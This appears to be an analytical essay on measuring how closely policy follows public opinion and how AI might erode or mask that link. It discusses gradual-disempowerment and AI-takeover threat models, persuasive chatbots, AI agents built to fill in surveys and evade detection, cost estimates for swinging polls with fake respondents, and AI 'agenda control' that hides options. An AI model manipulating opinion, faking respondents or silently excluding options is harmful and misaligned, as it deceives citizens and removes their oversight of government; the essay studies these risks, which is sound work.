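| 10 | 0.32 | 40% |
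| 30 | 0.63 | 79% |

Researchers who waited one year and thirty years would reach opposite conclusions about the same government, though both had measured it correctly.

Budgets can change a little every year, but a law either passes or doesn't, so following a proposal for a few more months can turn a failure into a success. During Bill Clinton's presidency, proposals to add prescription drugs to Medicare failed even though the affluent and interest groups strongly supported them. Congress created such a benefit in 2003. A proposal in a 1998 survey would therefore count as a failure if researchers tracked policy for four years after the survey, but as a success if they tracked it for six.

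The longer the window in which researchers look for a policy response, the more chances there are for a recession, a court ruling or a new party in power to change policy for other reasons. Researchers may miss the response if they look for only one year, but over thirty years they may count changes that would have happened anyway. Estimates from several windows are more useful than an estimate from any one, especially if policy starts to move soon after opinion does and keeps moving while opinion stays the same.

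Results also depend on the period. In *Holding Politicians Accountable*, Yglesias notes that measured responsiveness was highest in George W. Bush's first term and lowest in the mid-1960s, when Lyndon Johnson's government created Medicare, Medicaid and federal aid for education. He thinks Bush's term was a failure and Johnson's programmes greatly helped working- and middle-class people, so he doubts that responsiveness matters much. His comparison is a good reason not to treat responsiveness as a measure of how well a government serves people. But it doesn't show that citizens can do without influence, because another government that ignored opinion might do things most people come to regret.

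A researcher would predict almost no effect from a new shift in opinion using only the mid-1960s data, but a large effect using only the data from Bush's first two years. An average over many years hides this difference, which matters because the next shift will occur under one particular government.

### What pollsters don't ask

Researchers can study only the opinions that pollsters ask about, and pollsters tend to ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing. The Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey often used to study responsiveness, asks voters about five to ten issues that Congress is considering or has recently considered.

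Suppose that most people want 100 changes in policy. Politicians discuss 40 of them, pollsters ask only about those 40, and the government makes 24 of those. A researcher using these polls would report that the public gets what it wants 60% of the time. If the government makes none of the other 60 changes, the true figure is 24%.

Barabas (2016) compared studies that start with survey questions and then look for related policies with studies that start with the issues before Congress and then look for related surveys. The two approaches produced different results, so conclusions about responsiveness depend on which issues researchers include. He also notes that surveys often don't ask about concrete policy options.

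Gilens and Page argue that the proposals they studied are not limited to the narrow agenda in Washington. They also see an advantage in using survey questions that someone thought worth asking, because average citizens are more likely to have real opinions on those subjects. This is a fair defence of using the data to study well-known issues, but not obscure ones, on which organised interests may face less public scrutiny, or ideas that no politician has proposed.

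Even on famous issues, a survey may leave out the option people would most like. Bartels's *Muddled Majority* discusses the tax cuts that George W. Bush signed in 2001. Supporters often outnumbered opponents by two to one or more, but most Americans would have preferred a smaller cut that did more for people who were not rich. A researcher who asked only whether people favoured or opposed the cuts would have missed this preference and could have seen the cuts as a victory for public opinion. Bartels thinks policymakers responded only to the parts of public opinion that suited their own aims.

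Some evidence suggests that the public can get its concerns onto the agenda. *Who Leads?*, a study that uses social media data to compare the issues legislators and the public pay attention to, describes earlier work by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner. It reports their finding that when more Americans named the economy, health, the environment or foreign trade as the country's most important problem, Congress tended to hold a larger share of its hearings on that issue.

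This makes it less likely that politicians keep the public's main worries off the agenda. But holding a hearing on health doesn't commit Congress to doing what people want. The survey also records problems people have already noticed. A wish for something nobody has suggested would not appear in the surveys or the hearings.

### Larger and more sudden shifts

Existing estimates are most trustworthy for moderate, lasting shifts on well-known issues where government already has a policy it can adjust. If support for defence spending rises by ten points and stays there, past experience is a reasonable guide to the direction of government's response and a rough guide to its size. The estimates are less certain for larger shifts that build up over decades, but Page and Shapiro's results suggest policy usually moves with them.

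Past estimates give little idea of how much policy would change after a large, sudden shift in opinion. Suppose three governments each increase spending by 1% for every point that public demand rises, when demand rises by ten points or less. If demand rises by 30 points, the first government increases spending by 30%. The second stops at 10% because it can't get a larger increase through the legislature. The third loses an election to a party that doubles spending. Data on shifts of up to ten points would be identical for all three.

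Erikson's estimate of three laws for each point of mood can quickly become implausible when extended in a straight line to larger shifts. A 20-point rise would eventually bring 60 more liberal laws, or 60 fewer conservative ones, but the average Congress passes only about five more liberal laws than conservative ones.

Policy could respond either less or more strongly to very large shifts in opinion than to smaller ones. When the parties are evenly matched, a small swing can change which one controls Congress, while a further swing only adds to the winning party's majority. Gilens also suspects that parties with large majorities feel freer to pursue their own agenda. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a shift large enough to elect 60 sympathetic senators could lead to laws that smaller shifts had failed to produce.

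Rich and poor Americans usually rank proposals in much the same order, and people at different levels of political sophistication tend to change their opinions together. Researchers have therefore seen few cases in which poorer people came to want something very different while everyone else's views stayed the same. They can't assume that such a shift would have the same effect on policy as one across the whole public, even if it moved the national average by the same amount.

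## How AI enters the link between opinion and policy

All the estimates so far cover governments that needed their citizens to pay taxes on their wages, staff public services and serve in the armed forces, as well as to vote. Citizens could also strike or refuse to cooperate. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may weaken this dependence. People could then lose influence over the state gradually, without a coup or a sudden AI takeover.

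### Why governments might need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues think states stay roughly in line with what people want because of explicit controls, such as voting, and because states rely on human participation. A government that ignores people for too long may run short of money, workers or cooperation. If AI does most of the work and taxes on AI companies fund the state, the state depends much less on people's participation, so officials have less reason to care what people want, even if elections continue.

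Suppose that ten more points of public support raise a policy's chance of adoption by five percentage points, three because officials fear losing elections and two because they need a cooperative workforce. A study of responsiveness would estimate only the total. If AI removed the need for the workforce, the total would fall to three. Kulveit and colleagues expect the public to lose more influence than this, because economic power also shapes culture and political decisions, and they think the loss could become effectively irreversible.

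*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with today's rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from citizens' work. It argues that governments should tax AI use now, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. Two problems weaken the comparison. The paper describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, and Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people's work or taxes.

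### Whether everyone would lose power, or only most people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson replies that this story is convincing only if AI is misaligned, meaning it doesn't pursue what people want, or if a few people end up with most of the power. He argues that if AI takes over paid work, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and they would be few enough to agree on how to stop it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

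He also argues that a gradual loss of influence would give people years to study the problem and react, with AI to help them, whereas a coup may succeed before anyone can resist it.

Kulveit answered in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that he expects government AI to serve the institution rather than the person at its head. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say over it. A president could have AI systems that obey the president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't notice they were losing power and change the systems' goals. Another commenter adds that English kings did not give up power peacefully, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

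This dispute matters less for ordinary citizens than for their rulers. Davidson accepts that states would lose their incentive to put citizens' interests first once citizens' labour had no economic value. He mainly denies that rulers would lose control too. Even if he is right, a few dozen people could run a country very competently while the public had no influence.

Davidson suggests that giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests might help. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that millions of AI systems, each working for a different person, may struggle to act together, while companies and states coordinate more easily. On this view, people would still need a state committed to protecting their power.

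Kulveit's thesis is a prediction about AI that can replace most human work. Davidson hopes that people would respond in time, but they would have to notice the change first. AI already affects the polls, letters, consultations and bills that connect opinion with policy, so it may also affect what people would notice.

### Persuading voters

AI can change opinion before anyone measures it. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around ten points. These are large effects for one conversation, but the participants had agreed to take part and heard only one side. In a real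 campaign, both sides can use chatbots and voters can ignore them. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) reports that American campaigns already text voters using bots that sound like the candidate, but this doesn't show that the bots work. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that AI could manufacture agreement through persuasion instead of helping people reason. Policy might then follow opinion as closely as before, but more of that opinion would come from whoever ran the chatbots.

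### Fake respondents in real polls

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that fills in online surveys as a person would, keeping a consistent identity and remembering its earlier answers. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, it evaded detection 99.8% of the time. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election, 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have been enough to change the predicted winner.

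The numbers are so small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a candidate with a one-point lead is ahead by 15 respondents, so 16 fake ones can reverse the result. Most policy questions have wider margins. But it would not take many more fake respondents to create what looks like a shift in opinion. Page and Shapiro counted a change as significant when it reached about six points. To move support from 50% to 56% in a poll of 1,500, someone would need to add about 205 fake supporters:

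(750 + 205) / (1,500 + 205) ≈ 56%

At five cents each, their answers would cost about $10.

Getting AI respondents into the poll is the hard part. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that Westwood's system completed surveys it had a link to, but didn't have to join a survey company's panel, build up a believable history there and answer survey after survey without raising suspicion. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. They are still right to separate what AI can do from what has happened to real polls.

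In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents answering surveys on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five tests that caught many agents and almost no people. One test flags typing that is unusually fast or regular. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five, compared with 6% of online respondents at Prolific, 20% at Qualtrics and 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

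A study funded by Prolific was more reassuring. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies seemed to contain text not written by a human, compared with 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* But the study used people with good records on earlier surveys, and outside researchers can't check Prolific's detection tool. Zhang and colleagues may have overcounted, because people who paste in text or look up answers can also fail their tests. Both studies suggest that the problem is severe on Mechanical Turk and much smaller on the best platforms.

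Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew their tests to build an agent that could beat them. It was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That should deter anyone who wants to make money from surveys, but it wouldn't deter someone who wanted to change a result, since 205 such agents would cost less than $1,300.

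Fake poll respondents mainly make it harder to see how responsive government is. Suppose 50% of real people support a policy every year, but AI respondents grow from zero to 20% of the poll's sample, and 70% of them support the policy. Measured support rises to 54%, and the government seems to ignore a shift in opinion that never happened. If officials believe the poll and act on it, they also become less responsive to the real public. Zhang and colleagues found a bias of this kind in their own survey. Respondents on Mechanical Turk were significantly more accepting of using AI to answer surveys than people interviewed in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed suspected AI responses.

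### Polls with no respondents

Some researchers use AI to predict how a population would answer, instead of asking people. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure the accuracy of these predictions in real respondents:

r = V / G

G is the simulator's average squared error, added up over the possible answers. V is the same error for one person chosen at random, and r is the number of randomly chosen people who would together give results as accurate as the simulator's. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question with two answers, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. If the simulator is typically ten points off on each answer, G is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, and r is 0.48 / 0.02, or 24 people.

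Bang and colleagues tested how well sixteen AI models simulate survey answers. On 961 questions from older surveys, each model's answers were as informative as a sample of between 6 and 23 people, depending on the model. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49 people. Even a sample of 49 has a typical error of about seven points on a question that splits 60–40. Nearly half of the significant opinion changes that Page and Shapiro recorded were smaller than ten points, so a model's error could easily hide a real shift or be mistaken for one.

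Asking several models barely helps, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen models together were as informative as a survey of 25 people. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

An old poll predicts opinion much better. For 44 questions that a pollster repeated within five weeks, the earlier result predicted the later one as accurately as a survey of 286 people would have. When the researchers gave the earlier result to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the model adjusted it by less than one point on average, and its prediction was as accurate as a survey of 390 people. Staying close to the last poll works well here because opinion usually changes little over a few weeks. This result is not evidence that a simulator would detect a sudden change.

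Simulators can also get the whole public right and its parts wrong. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, explain that errors can cancel out in an average while distorting the differences between groups. In this imaginary case, each group makes up half of the population:

| | Real support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 70% | 60% |
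| Richer half | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 55% | 55% |

The overall figure is exactly right, but the preference gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10. A researcher who used such data to study whose opinions influence policy would conclude that rich and poor agree far more than they do. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) describes a real test by G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight, in which simulated answers were off by about eight points for the average demographic group, and by as much as 15 for black Americans' disapproval of Donald Trump. Newer models are probably better, but Bang and colleagues still found them least accurate for populations with less presence online, such as those of many African and Latin American countries.

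Simulators could still raise responsiveness if people used them alongside real polls. Bang and colleagues found that the best model's prediction for a demographic or political group was as accurate as a survey of 27 members of that group. When they also gave the model the real result for the whole population, its prediction was as accurate as a survey of 163 members. They didn't test legislative districts, but if the method works there too, it could give legislators cheap estimates of local opinion. The New Mexico experiment suggests that some would act on them. But officials may consult the simulation instead of the public, and so respond to what people used to think. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

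### Letters that cost nothing to write

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that response rates differed by only 2% overall. Legislators replied equally often to both kinds of email about guns and health, but somewhat less often to the AI's emails about policing, taxes and reproductive rights. Mistakes revealed that some emails were written by AI, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father.

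GPT-3 is now very old, and current models seldom make mistakes like that. But Kreps and Kriner measured replies rather than votes, and a legislator's office may answer a letter politely and then forget it.

They worried more that legislators would no longer be able to judge from letters how much people care. Suppose 100 people in a district care strongly about a bill and 900 care a little. If a good letter takes an hour, perhaps only the 100 will write. If AI can draft one in a minute, all 1,000 might, and then the legislator couldn't tell that a few people care far more than the rest. A single person could also send 1,000 letters under different names.

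Legislators' offices already show signs of struggling with the messages they receive. In testimony to the House of Representatives, the political scientist Michael Neblo (2025) said that congressional offices receive a growing number of messages but have limited means of understanding them. Staff may see digital messages that take little effort to send as less authentic. McCabe writes in *Arguing with the machine* that legislators across the country report long exchanges in which one constituent answers every message with another polished essay of several thousand words. These accounts are impressions, and it's hard to say how much of the increase is due to AI. If staff respond by discounting all mail, people with a serious problem will find it harder to get their representative's attention, and representatives will become less responsive to them.

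AI could also help people who have trouble writing a formal letter. Brazil's voting machines changed health spending partly because they let people who couldn't read well cast valid votes. A tool that helped similar people explain their needs in writing might make government more responsive to them, as long as officials kept reading the letters.

Officials are using AI too. The British MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that he gets more than 500 emails a week and that many MPs use tools such as ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches. A 2023 study by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, described in The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, found that AI-assisted replies could increase constituents' trust. AI might therefore disguise a lack of responsiveness. Villagers in Indonesia became more satisfied after voting directly on local projects, even when they chose the same kinds of project as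 before. People who get prompt, personal replies may likewise feel that their representative listens, whether or not their letters ever affect a vote.

### Consultations that AI reads

Government agencies often have to invite public comments before they make new rules. In 2017, America's communications regulator received 21.7 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. One student used a script to generate about seven million of them. Kreps and Kriner recount that the fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. Language models can now make every comment different, so similar fraud would no longer be exposed by repeated text.

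Agencies have begun to use AI to read the comments as well. The British government's tool Consult lists the themes in a set of responses. Officials check the list, and the tool then assigns each response to one or more themes. In 2025, the Scottish Government tried Consult on more than 2,000 responses about how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The British government reported that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials who had read the responses themselves.

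This is encouraging, but the government was assessing its own tool, and other kinds of accuracy matter besides agreement on the main themes. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the number who raise a point is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The most useful response may make a point that nobody else raises. Suppose 20 out of 2,000 people describe an injury that the proposed rules wouldn't prevent, and the tool files 15 of their responses under "general safety concerns". The ranking of the main themes would hardly change, but officials might miss the gap in the rules.

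Tools like this could raise responsiveness where officials would otherwise read only a sample of the comments or skim them. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* makes a similar case for helping legislators make sense of their mail. But accurate sorting doesn't show how many people are behind the comments or whether policy changes as a result, which is much harder to measure. If a company generates 10,000 different objections to a rule, a tool can sort them all correctly without showing that they came from one source.

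### Drafting laws and running agencies

Officials also use AI to write policy. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026) reported that congressional lawyers were struggling with a large volume of AI-generated proposals from congressional offices and outside groups, and that many of the proposals were full of errors. Politico interviewed eight people who were current or former officials of the House Office of Legislative Counsel or had worked with it.

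Few rules limit the use of AI in legislative work. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how a member of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff left Anthropic's Claude credited on a piece of legislative work. Using AI to write it broke neither the law nor House rules. The House and Senate have some rules on AI, but staff understand them poorly, and nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone who had been formally disciplined for breaking them.

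Bad drafting has other causes besides AI. TaxProf Blog's *AI slop floods legislative counsel after decades of declining congressional capacity* (2026) argues that Congress has relied less and less on experienced specialists, perhaps since the 1970s. In the older system, members made the broad policy choices and a small group of experts turned them into law.

That division of labour matters for public influence because most voters have views about the direction of policy, not its details. A member of Congress who promises stricter rules on pollution needs someone to write the bill. AI could help a small congressional office draft it without waiting for a lawyer, which would raise responsiveness. But if the draft contains a mistake that lets polluters escape the rules, the member will have voted as the public wanted without changing policy. Studies that measure responsiveness by legislators'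 votes would miss this failure. And if lawyers spend their time repairing bad drafts, good bills may have to wait. Politico's report documents the strain on the lawyers' office, but not whether that strain has stopped any bill the public wanted.

Agencies have used AI for more than drafting. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to identify federal regulations for repeal. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. A tool like this lets an administration change rules faster. That could help the public if a new administration is doing what voters asked for, but an administration that ignores voters can use the tool just as effectively.

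*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that automation can erode officials' own expertise, which makes AI-based decisions increasingly hard to reverse even when public values have shifted. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure this effect. But a slow loss of flexibility would be easy to overlook, because policy could still move in the direction the public wanted. If reliance on AI halved the yearly response to opinion in the earlier model of the American states, for example, policy would eventually move only half as far.

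## How well these studies could detect a loss of influence

If relying on AI halved the effect of public opinion on policy, researchers would have to measure that effect in the same way before and after the change, with enough data to tell a real fall from chance. For the United States, Enns's estimate for the public as a whole is a reasonable baseline, because it accounts for interest groups and doesn't require separating the influence of rich and poor. His slope is 2.95, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.40, and comes from 1,779 proposals in surveys over 22 years.

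### How large a fall would have to be

Enns did not work out how large a change in this slope researchers could detect, so the figures below are our own, calculated from his. His data contain about 81 proposals a year. If future surveys cover proposals at the same rate, then:

Standard error of the new slope = 0.40 × √(22 / number of new years)

The standard error of a single year's slope is about 1.9, so a slope has to be at least about 3.7 (1.96 standard errors) away from zero to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A typical year's slope would therefore fail this test even if public opinion mattered as much as ever.

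The old slope is an estimate too, so comparing it with a new one involves two sources of error:

Smallest detectable fall = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.40² + new standard error²)

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly indicates a change one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five.

| New data | Standard error of the new slope | Smallest fall that researchers could reliably detect |
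|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.88 | More than 100% |
| 5 years | 0.84 | 88% |
| 10 years | 0.59 | 68% |
| 22 years | 0.40 | 54% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 38% |

With the original slope, the chance of adoption runs from about 12% for the least popular proposal to 71% for the most popular. If the slope fell by 88% and a proposal halfway between them in popularity kept the same chance, the range would shrink to 32–40%. So five years of data would reliably reveal a change only if popularity almost completely stopped mattering.

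Even with unlimited new data, researchers couldn't reliably detect a fall in influence of less than 38%, because the error in the slope estimated from the old data would remain. To detect a halving of influence within five years, they would need about 2,400 new proposals, which is six times as many a year as Gilens collected.

These figures are probably optimistic. The calculations treat each proposal as a separate piece of evidence, but Gilens's data include at least nine questions about one trade agreement. They also treat the two periods as comparable, but research by Agustin Markarian and colleagues, discussed by Grossmann in the Niskanen Center podcast *Which groups win policy under each party?*, finds that different groups' opinions prevail under Democrats and Republicans. Gilens also found that policy became much less responsive to every income group during George W. Bush's presidency.

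If the true slope normally differs between five-year periods by about 0.5 (one standard deviation), including that variation in the calculation raises the smallest fall in influence detectable after five years from 88% to just over 100%. Researchers then couldn't count on noticing even if the public lost all its influence.

### How long the answer would take

Gilens gave each proposal four years to become policy. If researchers used surveys from 2027 to 2031, they wouldn't have all the outcomes until 2035. They could shorten the wait to two years, since most proposals that pass do so by then, but they would have to recalculate the old slope with the same two-year limit.

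A gradual loss is harder to detect than a sudden one. Suppose the public's influence is 10% below its old level in the first year, 20% below in the second, and 50% below in the fifth. Over the five years, influence averages about 30% below its old level, a fall too small to detect reliably even with unlimited new data.

The baseline also ends in 2002, so a much lower slope for 2027 to 2031 could reflect a fall that happened by 2010 for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers could fill most of this gap now from archived polls, because they can already look up what happened to the proposals. Adding 22 years of old data would improve the five-year comparison only slightly, from 88% to 84%, but it would show how responsive policy was shortly before AI came into wide use.

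### When the slope stays high but influence falls

More data wouldn't help detect a loss of influence if the slope between public support and policy adoption stopped measuring influence. Suppose most voters and most legislators' staff ask the same AI system about 20 proposals, and its answers support ten and criticise the other ten. Public support settles at 70% for the first ten and 30% for the rest. Congress passes eight of the first ten and two of the others. Proposals with 40 points more support would then be 60 percentage points more likely to pass, which would make the government look very responsive. But Congress would have passed the same laws even if voters had ignored the system and wanted something else.

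An elite could do the same without AI, as Bagg warns in *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want* (2026). If that elite also shaped the agenda of every party that could win, voters couldn't get a different policy even by changing the government.

Influence could also disappear from decisions that pollsters never ask about. Suppose polls cover half of all government decisions, and opinion has a slope of 0.5 on both the decisions they cover and the rest. AI then helps agencies make many more technical rules, so the decisions that polls don't cover grow to 80% of the total, and opinion stops affecting those decisions. The average slope across all decisions falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but researchers who rely on polls still find 0.5.

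Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, warns that changes in responsiveness might go undetected for this reason. He examined hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and found that opinion was mostly unrelated to policy outcomes. On prominent issues with media attention, the relationship was negative. Burstein, in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, started from a random sample of policy proposals and found instead that the public can prevail, though usually only when it is paying attention to an issue, which is seldom. On most issues there was so little political activity that organised interests didn't necessarily get their way either. Since the two studies disagree about prominent issues, the relationship between opinion and policy on issues that pollsters cover is a poor guide to the rest.

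Even among the issues that pollsters cover, some matter much more than others. *Who Leads?* cites Jones and Baumgartner's question of how representative a government is if it follows the public on low-priority issues and ignores it on high-priority ones. Researchers can't answer that question with a slope that gives every proposal equal weight.

AI may also affect which options people consider. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls this agenda control and says it would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. For example, if a city's AI system listed housing plans but left out the one most residents would have liked, pollsters might never ask about that plan, and the council could still follow public opinion on all the others.

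Finally, the slope for the whole public would hardly change if only poorer people lost their influence, because overall public support for proposals is so similar to support among the affluent.

### When the slope falls but influence rises

Enns and Gilens both measure responsiveness in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a proposal's chance of passing to its chance of failing. This measure can make a more responsive government look less responsive. In the following imaginary case, a gridlocked Congress becomes productive, and public opinion is the only reason popular proposals do better than unpopular ones.

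| | Popular proposals adopted | Unpopular proposals adopted | Difference in chance | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridlocked Congress | 20% | 2% | 18 points | 2.5 |
| Productive Congress | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.8 |

Popularity adds more than twice as much to a proposal's chances in the productive Congress as in the less productive one, but the difference in log-odds, which determines the slope, is more than a quarter smaller. Anyone monitoring responsiveness should therefore report the difference in probability as well as the slope.

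False alarms can have other causes. In the example of the ten issues, congruence fell even though average citizens gained influence. Demands can fade from surveys when the government meets them promptly. Fake respondents can also hide what real people want.

A warning system based on measured responsiveness would have signalled a loss of influence in the mid-1960s, the period whose programmes Yglesias praises. The warning might have been correct, since citizens may have had little influence over a government that happened to treat them well. An AI-run government could also treat people well while giving them little influence.

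### Compared to what?

Scudder and Grillos recommend comparing governments instead of looking for one right level of responsiveness. They cite research from Latin America that linked citizens' perceptions of fraud to a poor match between policy and opinion. In Europe, parliaments' ideological positions are closer to the public's where turnout is high. Scudder and Grillos think such findings give some reason to treat relatively low congruence as a sign of undemocratic procedures. But the evidence is only correlational, and people may also vote more when parliament already represents them well.

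They would also expect more congruence when, for example, people are well informed or a policy depends on citizens' cooperation. If officials replaced that cooperation with AI, they might point out that this reason for following opinion no longer applied. But people who worry about gradual disempowerment are worried about this very change, so lowering the benchmark in response would be a mistake.

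Scudder and Grillos recommend also measuring uptake, meaning whether officials listen to people and consider their views fairly. Officials might do so and still reject a popular proposal because it would violate a minority's constitutional rights or because its supporters have been misinformed. Measuring uptake would help distinguish people whom officials ignored from people whose views they considered but rejected. But Scudder and Grillos acknowledge that few researchers have studied listening empirically. AI also makes listening easier to fake, so a prompt, personal reply is no longer good evidence that anyone has read a letter. A draft law that changed after officials received a new objection would be better evidence.

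More fundamentally, responsiveness may be the wrong thing to monitor. In *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory*, the political theorist Andrew Sabl (2015) observes that political scientists who study the United States often treat responsiveness as a key sign of democratic quality and cite "democratic theory" in support, although democratic theorists almost universally reject that standard. Many theorists care more about whether the procedures are fair. Sabl argues that pure responsiveness is not value-neutral or particularly persuasive as an ideal, and he advises researchers to explain why their findings would trouble people who hold other theories of democracy.

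Sabl also criticises the theorists. He thinks they should respect the opinions people actually hold more, and worry more about evidence that the median voter's opinions have little independent effect on policy. In a short Washington Monthly piece about the article, he adds that people who measure politics need a rough agreement on what they are measuring, but that theorists are right to be dissatisfied with the simplification this requires.

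His argument is a good reason not to treat every fall in responsiveness as a loss for democracy. If the slope fell by a third because courts had started protecting minorities better, many theorists would approve. A fall to almost nothing is different, because even Scudder and Grillos, who sympathise with theories based on fair procedures, consider a system deficient if policy doesn't respond to people's preferences at all. People with very different ideas of democracy could therefore agree that such a fall is alarming. Five years of data might reveal it, but by then the public would already have lost nearly all its influence.

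### Better records of opinion and policy

Pollsters could make the comparison more sensitive by asking some fixed questions every year and adding questions about a random sample of current government decisions. The fixed questions would allow comparison with the past, and many could come from the repeated questions behind Stimson and Coggins's series on separate policy areas. The random sample, similar to Burstein's, would cover decisions that pollsters usually miss.

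Pollsters should put these questions to a probability sample, which is selected at random from the whole population, rather than to volunteers who sign up. This would make it much harder for someone to enter thousands of AI agents in the survey, although real participants could still use AI to write their answers.

One American study suggests that researchers can keep a large panel going. For *Support for authoritarianism and use of force* (2025), researchers invited 9,179 members of a national cohort to take a survey in mid-2025, and 8,248 (89.9%) responded, spending a median of almost 24 minutes on it. The response rate doesn't show how many people would agree to join such a panel.

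The survey's margin of error was about 1.5 percentage points on a question that split people evenly. With two independent samples like this, a researcher could detect a change in opinion of about two points, compared with the six that Page and Shapiro required. But interviewing more people doesn't increase the number of policies, which limits statistical power.

Researchers would need about 480 proposals a year to detect a halving of public influence within five years, so each member of the panel would have to answer only some of the questions. If each person answered 40, about 690 people would answer each question, and the margin of error would rise to about five points. That is precise enough to tell popular proposals from unpopular ones, but not to track small changes in opinion on each proposal.

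Referendums avoid fake respondents, but they cover few policies. The thousands of legislative votes Matsusaka studied concerned only 33 laws in 10 states, and votes on the same law aren't independent evidence.

Someone also has to determine whether the government adopted each proposal, which took Gilens and his assistants a lot of research. Language models could greatly reduce this work. In an early test, *Multiclass Classification of Policy Documents with Large Language Models* (2023) used two models to sort policy documents into categories and left the documents they disagreed on for people to classify. The models agreed on 65% of the documents and were right about 83% of those. If people classified the other 35% perfectly, overall accuracy would be about 89%.

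Current models are much better, but deciding whether a law does what a survey question described is also harder than sorting documents. Even a small error rate could cause a false alarm. Suppose that popular proposals have a 50% chance of adoption and unpopular ones 20%, and that a model classifies 90% of adopted proposals and 90% of failed ones correctly. The measured rates would be:

Popular: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 50% = 50%

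Unpopular: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

The difference shrinks from 30 points to 24. If people had classified the old proposals without error and a model classified the new ones, public influence would seem to have fallen by a fifth. To prevent this, researchers should use the same model to reclassify the old proposals and have people check a random sample from both periods. Checking that two models agree is not enough, because different models often make the same mistakes.

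### Measuring who makes the decisions

Moon and Boudreaux propose directly measuring human control over decisions. They look at decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members to settle the decision.

For example, if five people decide by majority vote, any three form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten. If AI systems took two of the five seats, only one of the ten would consist entirely of people. If they took a third seat, none would, and the AI systems could decide every question alone. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything.

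These measures could show a loss of control much sooner than the national slope, since anyone who knows a committee's rules can count its coalitions. But real authority often differs from formal authority. A committee's five members could all be human and still approve whatever an AI system recommends. The measures also concern human control in general, not the public's influence, so a committee of five people who ignored public opinion would get a perfect score.

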